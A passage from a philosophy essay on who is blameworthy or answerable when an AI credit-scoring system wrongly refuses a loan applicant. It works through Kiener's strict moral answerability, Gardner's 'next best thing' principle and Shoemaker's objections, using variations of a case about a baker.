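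But enablers can act on this duty only if they can estimate the risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that a control gap in an artificial agent is due to a failure by its enablers, and that a blameless accident falls within acceptable risk, however harmful. These claims do not account for a dangerous fault that nobody could have detected. Suppose a hidden fault makes the lender's system wrongly refuse 60 people a month. It seems better to say that the system has a control gap from the first day, but that the lender is not to blame until it could have discovered the fault.

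### Owing an answer without being at fault

The people refused in those first months may still want someone to answer for what happened. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child despite driving carefully. If the driver dismissed this as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the child's parents. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer, which might only be that he took care and that the accident was beyond his control.

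Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if they

- caused it or contributed to it, and
- had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

As in law, "strict" here means that the person need not be at fault. But a driver who is strictly answerable can avoid blame by showing that he took care, which would make no difference under strict liability in law.

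To support this view, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. Someone who fails to take their children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had an obligation to protect pedestrians, and after the accident the next best thing includes answering to the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes them, but accepts that the argument is not conclusive.

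The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. On this view, a driver who took every precaution has nothing to answer for, because he has no reason to change how he makes decisions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues discuss Shoemaker's further objection that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did. A driver who could not have seen a child coming had no such opportunity.

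Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity to respond to the reasons against hitting a child, and that this was enough. Drivers respond to those reasons when they check their brakes and slow down near schools, because they take these precautions to avoid hitting a child.

This shows that the driver had an opportunity, but doesn't explain why he owes an answer even though he used it well. Kiener needs Gardner's idea about the next best thing to explain that. Shoemaker could agree that the driver should be kind to the parents and tell them what happened, but deny that this is a form of responsibility. The disagreement matters most when nobody volunteers an explanation. If Kiener is right, the parents are entitled to demand one, and so is a loan applicant whose lender would rather not give one.

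As with foresight, whether someone is answerable depends largely on how we describe the harm. Kiener limits the obligation to the types of harm that go with a person's activity or role, because people who had to guard against harm of any kind would be answerable for every harm they helped to cause. Every lender should guard against wrongly refusing creditworthy people, so the lender would be answerable to the baker.

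Many other people would be answerable too. Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because engineers, testers, regulators and users may all contribute to a harm that they had a duty to guard against. Each is answerable for the whole harm, since having more contributors excuses no one. However, people whose plans never took effect are not answerable. For example, if a manager had written a rule to refuse the baker if the system approved her, the manager would not be answerable for the system's refusal, because the rule was never applied.

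When many people are responsible for an outcome, it is impractical to demand an answer from all of them and unfair to pick a few arbitrarily. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, suggests that someone can solve this by taking responsibility, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable. He treats this as a power that philosophers have neglected. The lender could ask a senior manager to take on this role before release and print the manager's name on every refusal letter. The baker would then not need to work out which of the seven groups of contributors to approach.

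### Three versions of the baker's refusal

Suppose an engineer runs the postcode test and finds that the system refuses reliable people from the town where the factory closed. The head of lending reads the result but releases the system to meet a deadline. The system then refuses the baker, who would have repaid. The head of lending knew about the risk and could have prevented the refusal by delaying the release, so the case meets all the conditions for tracing. The engineer reported the fault and is not to blame, but on Kiener's view may still owe the baker an answer for helping to build the system.

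Now suppose nobody ran the test. D'Amour and colleagues published evidence in 2020 that systems with equal scores on ordinary tests can behave very differently in use, but nobody at the lender has read it. Fischer and Tognazzini discuss similar ignorance in another of Vargas's examples. Paulina, on her first visit to Florida, takes her two-year-old son to a park and freezes in terror when an alligator approaches him. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that she is responsible for failing to save him. If she is, they think it is because she should have found out about Florida's wildlife beforehand.

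Far more people know about alligators in Florida than about research on machine learning. But the lender chose to use a learned system for decisions that matter a great deal to applicants, and it could have hired someone who knew the research. So it is to blame unless it had a good excuse for not knowing, such as that the evidence came out only a week before the release.

In the last version, the lender keeps up with the research, runs every recommended test and monitors its refusals. It fine-tunes the system on customer letters that look harmless, and this makes the system less likely to approve loans for self-employed people, an effect nobody has described. The lender could have avoided refusing the baker by not using the system or by not fine-tuning it, but it had no good reason to do either.

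| | Could the lender have prevented the refusal? | Is anyone to blame? | Does the lender owe the baker an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risk, ignored | Yes, and it knew how | Yes | Yes |
| Published risk, unread | Yes, with a test it did not run | Yes, unless there was a good excuse | Yes |
| Risk nobody had described | Yes, but it had no reason to | No | Yes for Kiener, no for Shoemaker |

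A risk that nobody has described in detail may still have been described in general terms. Experiments since 2025 have shown that training on harmless-looking data can change unrelated behaviour, so a lender can now foresee this general kind of effect and has reason to test a system widely after fine-tuning and monitor its decisions. The lender in the last version did both and is not at fault. A lender that did neither could be to blame for the same refusal, even though nobody could have told it exactly what to look for.

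Someone can also have control and full knowledge without being to blame. Suppose the faulty system wrongly refuses 20 in every 1,000 reliable applicants from the town, the loan officers wrongly refuse 40, and there was no better option. If the head of lending released the system for these reasons, the release was justified. Baum and colleagues distinguish a justification, which shows that the person did nothing wrong, from an excuse, which admits a wrong but shows that blame would be unfair. The head of lending still owes the baker an answer, and the justification would be part of it.

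Conversely, a lender can be at fault without being to blame for a particular refusal. Suppose it skipped the postcode test, but the system refused the baker because a credit agency had wrongly recorded a default in her name. The lender is to blame for leaving a control gap open, but we cannot trace the refusal to the missing test, because the test would not have revealed the agency's error.

An answer does not get the baker her loan. But if Gardner is right, the lender's reason to treat her fairly still applies after the mistake, and the next best thing is for a loan officer to look at her application again.
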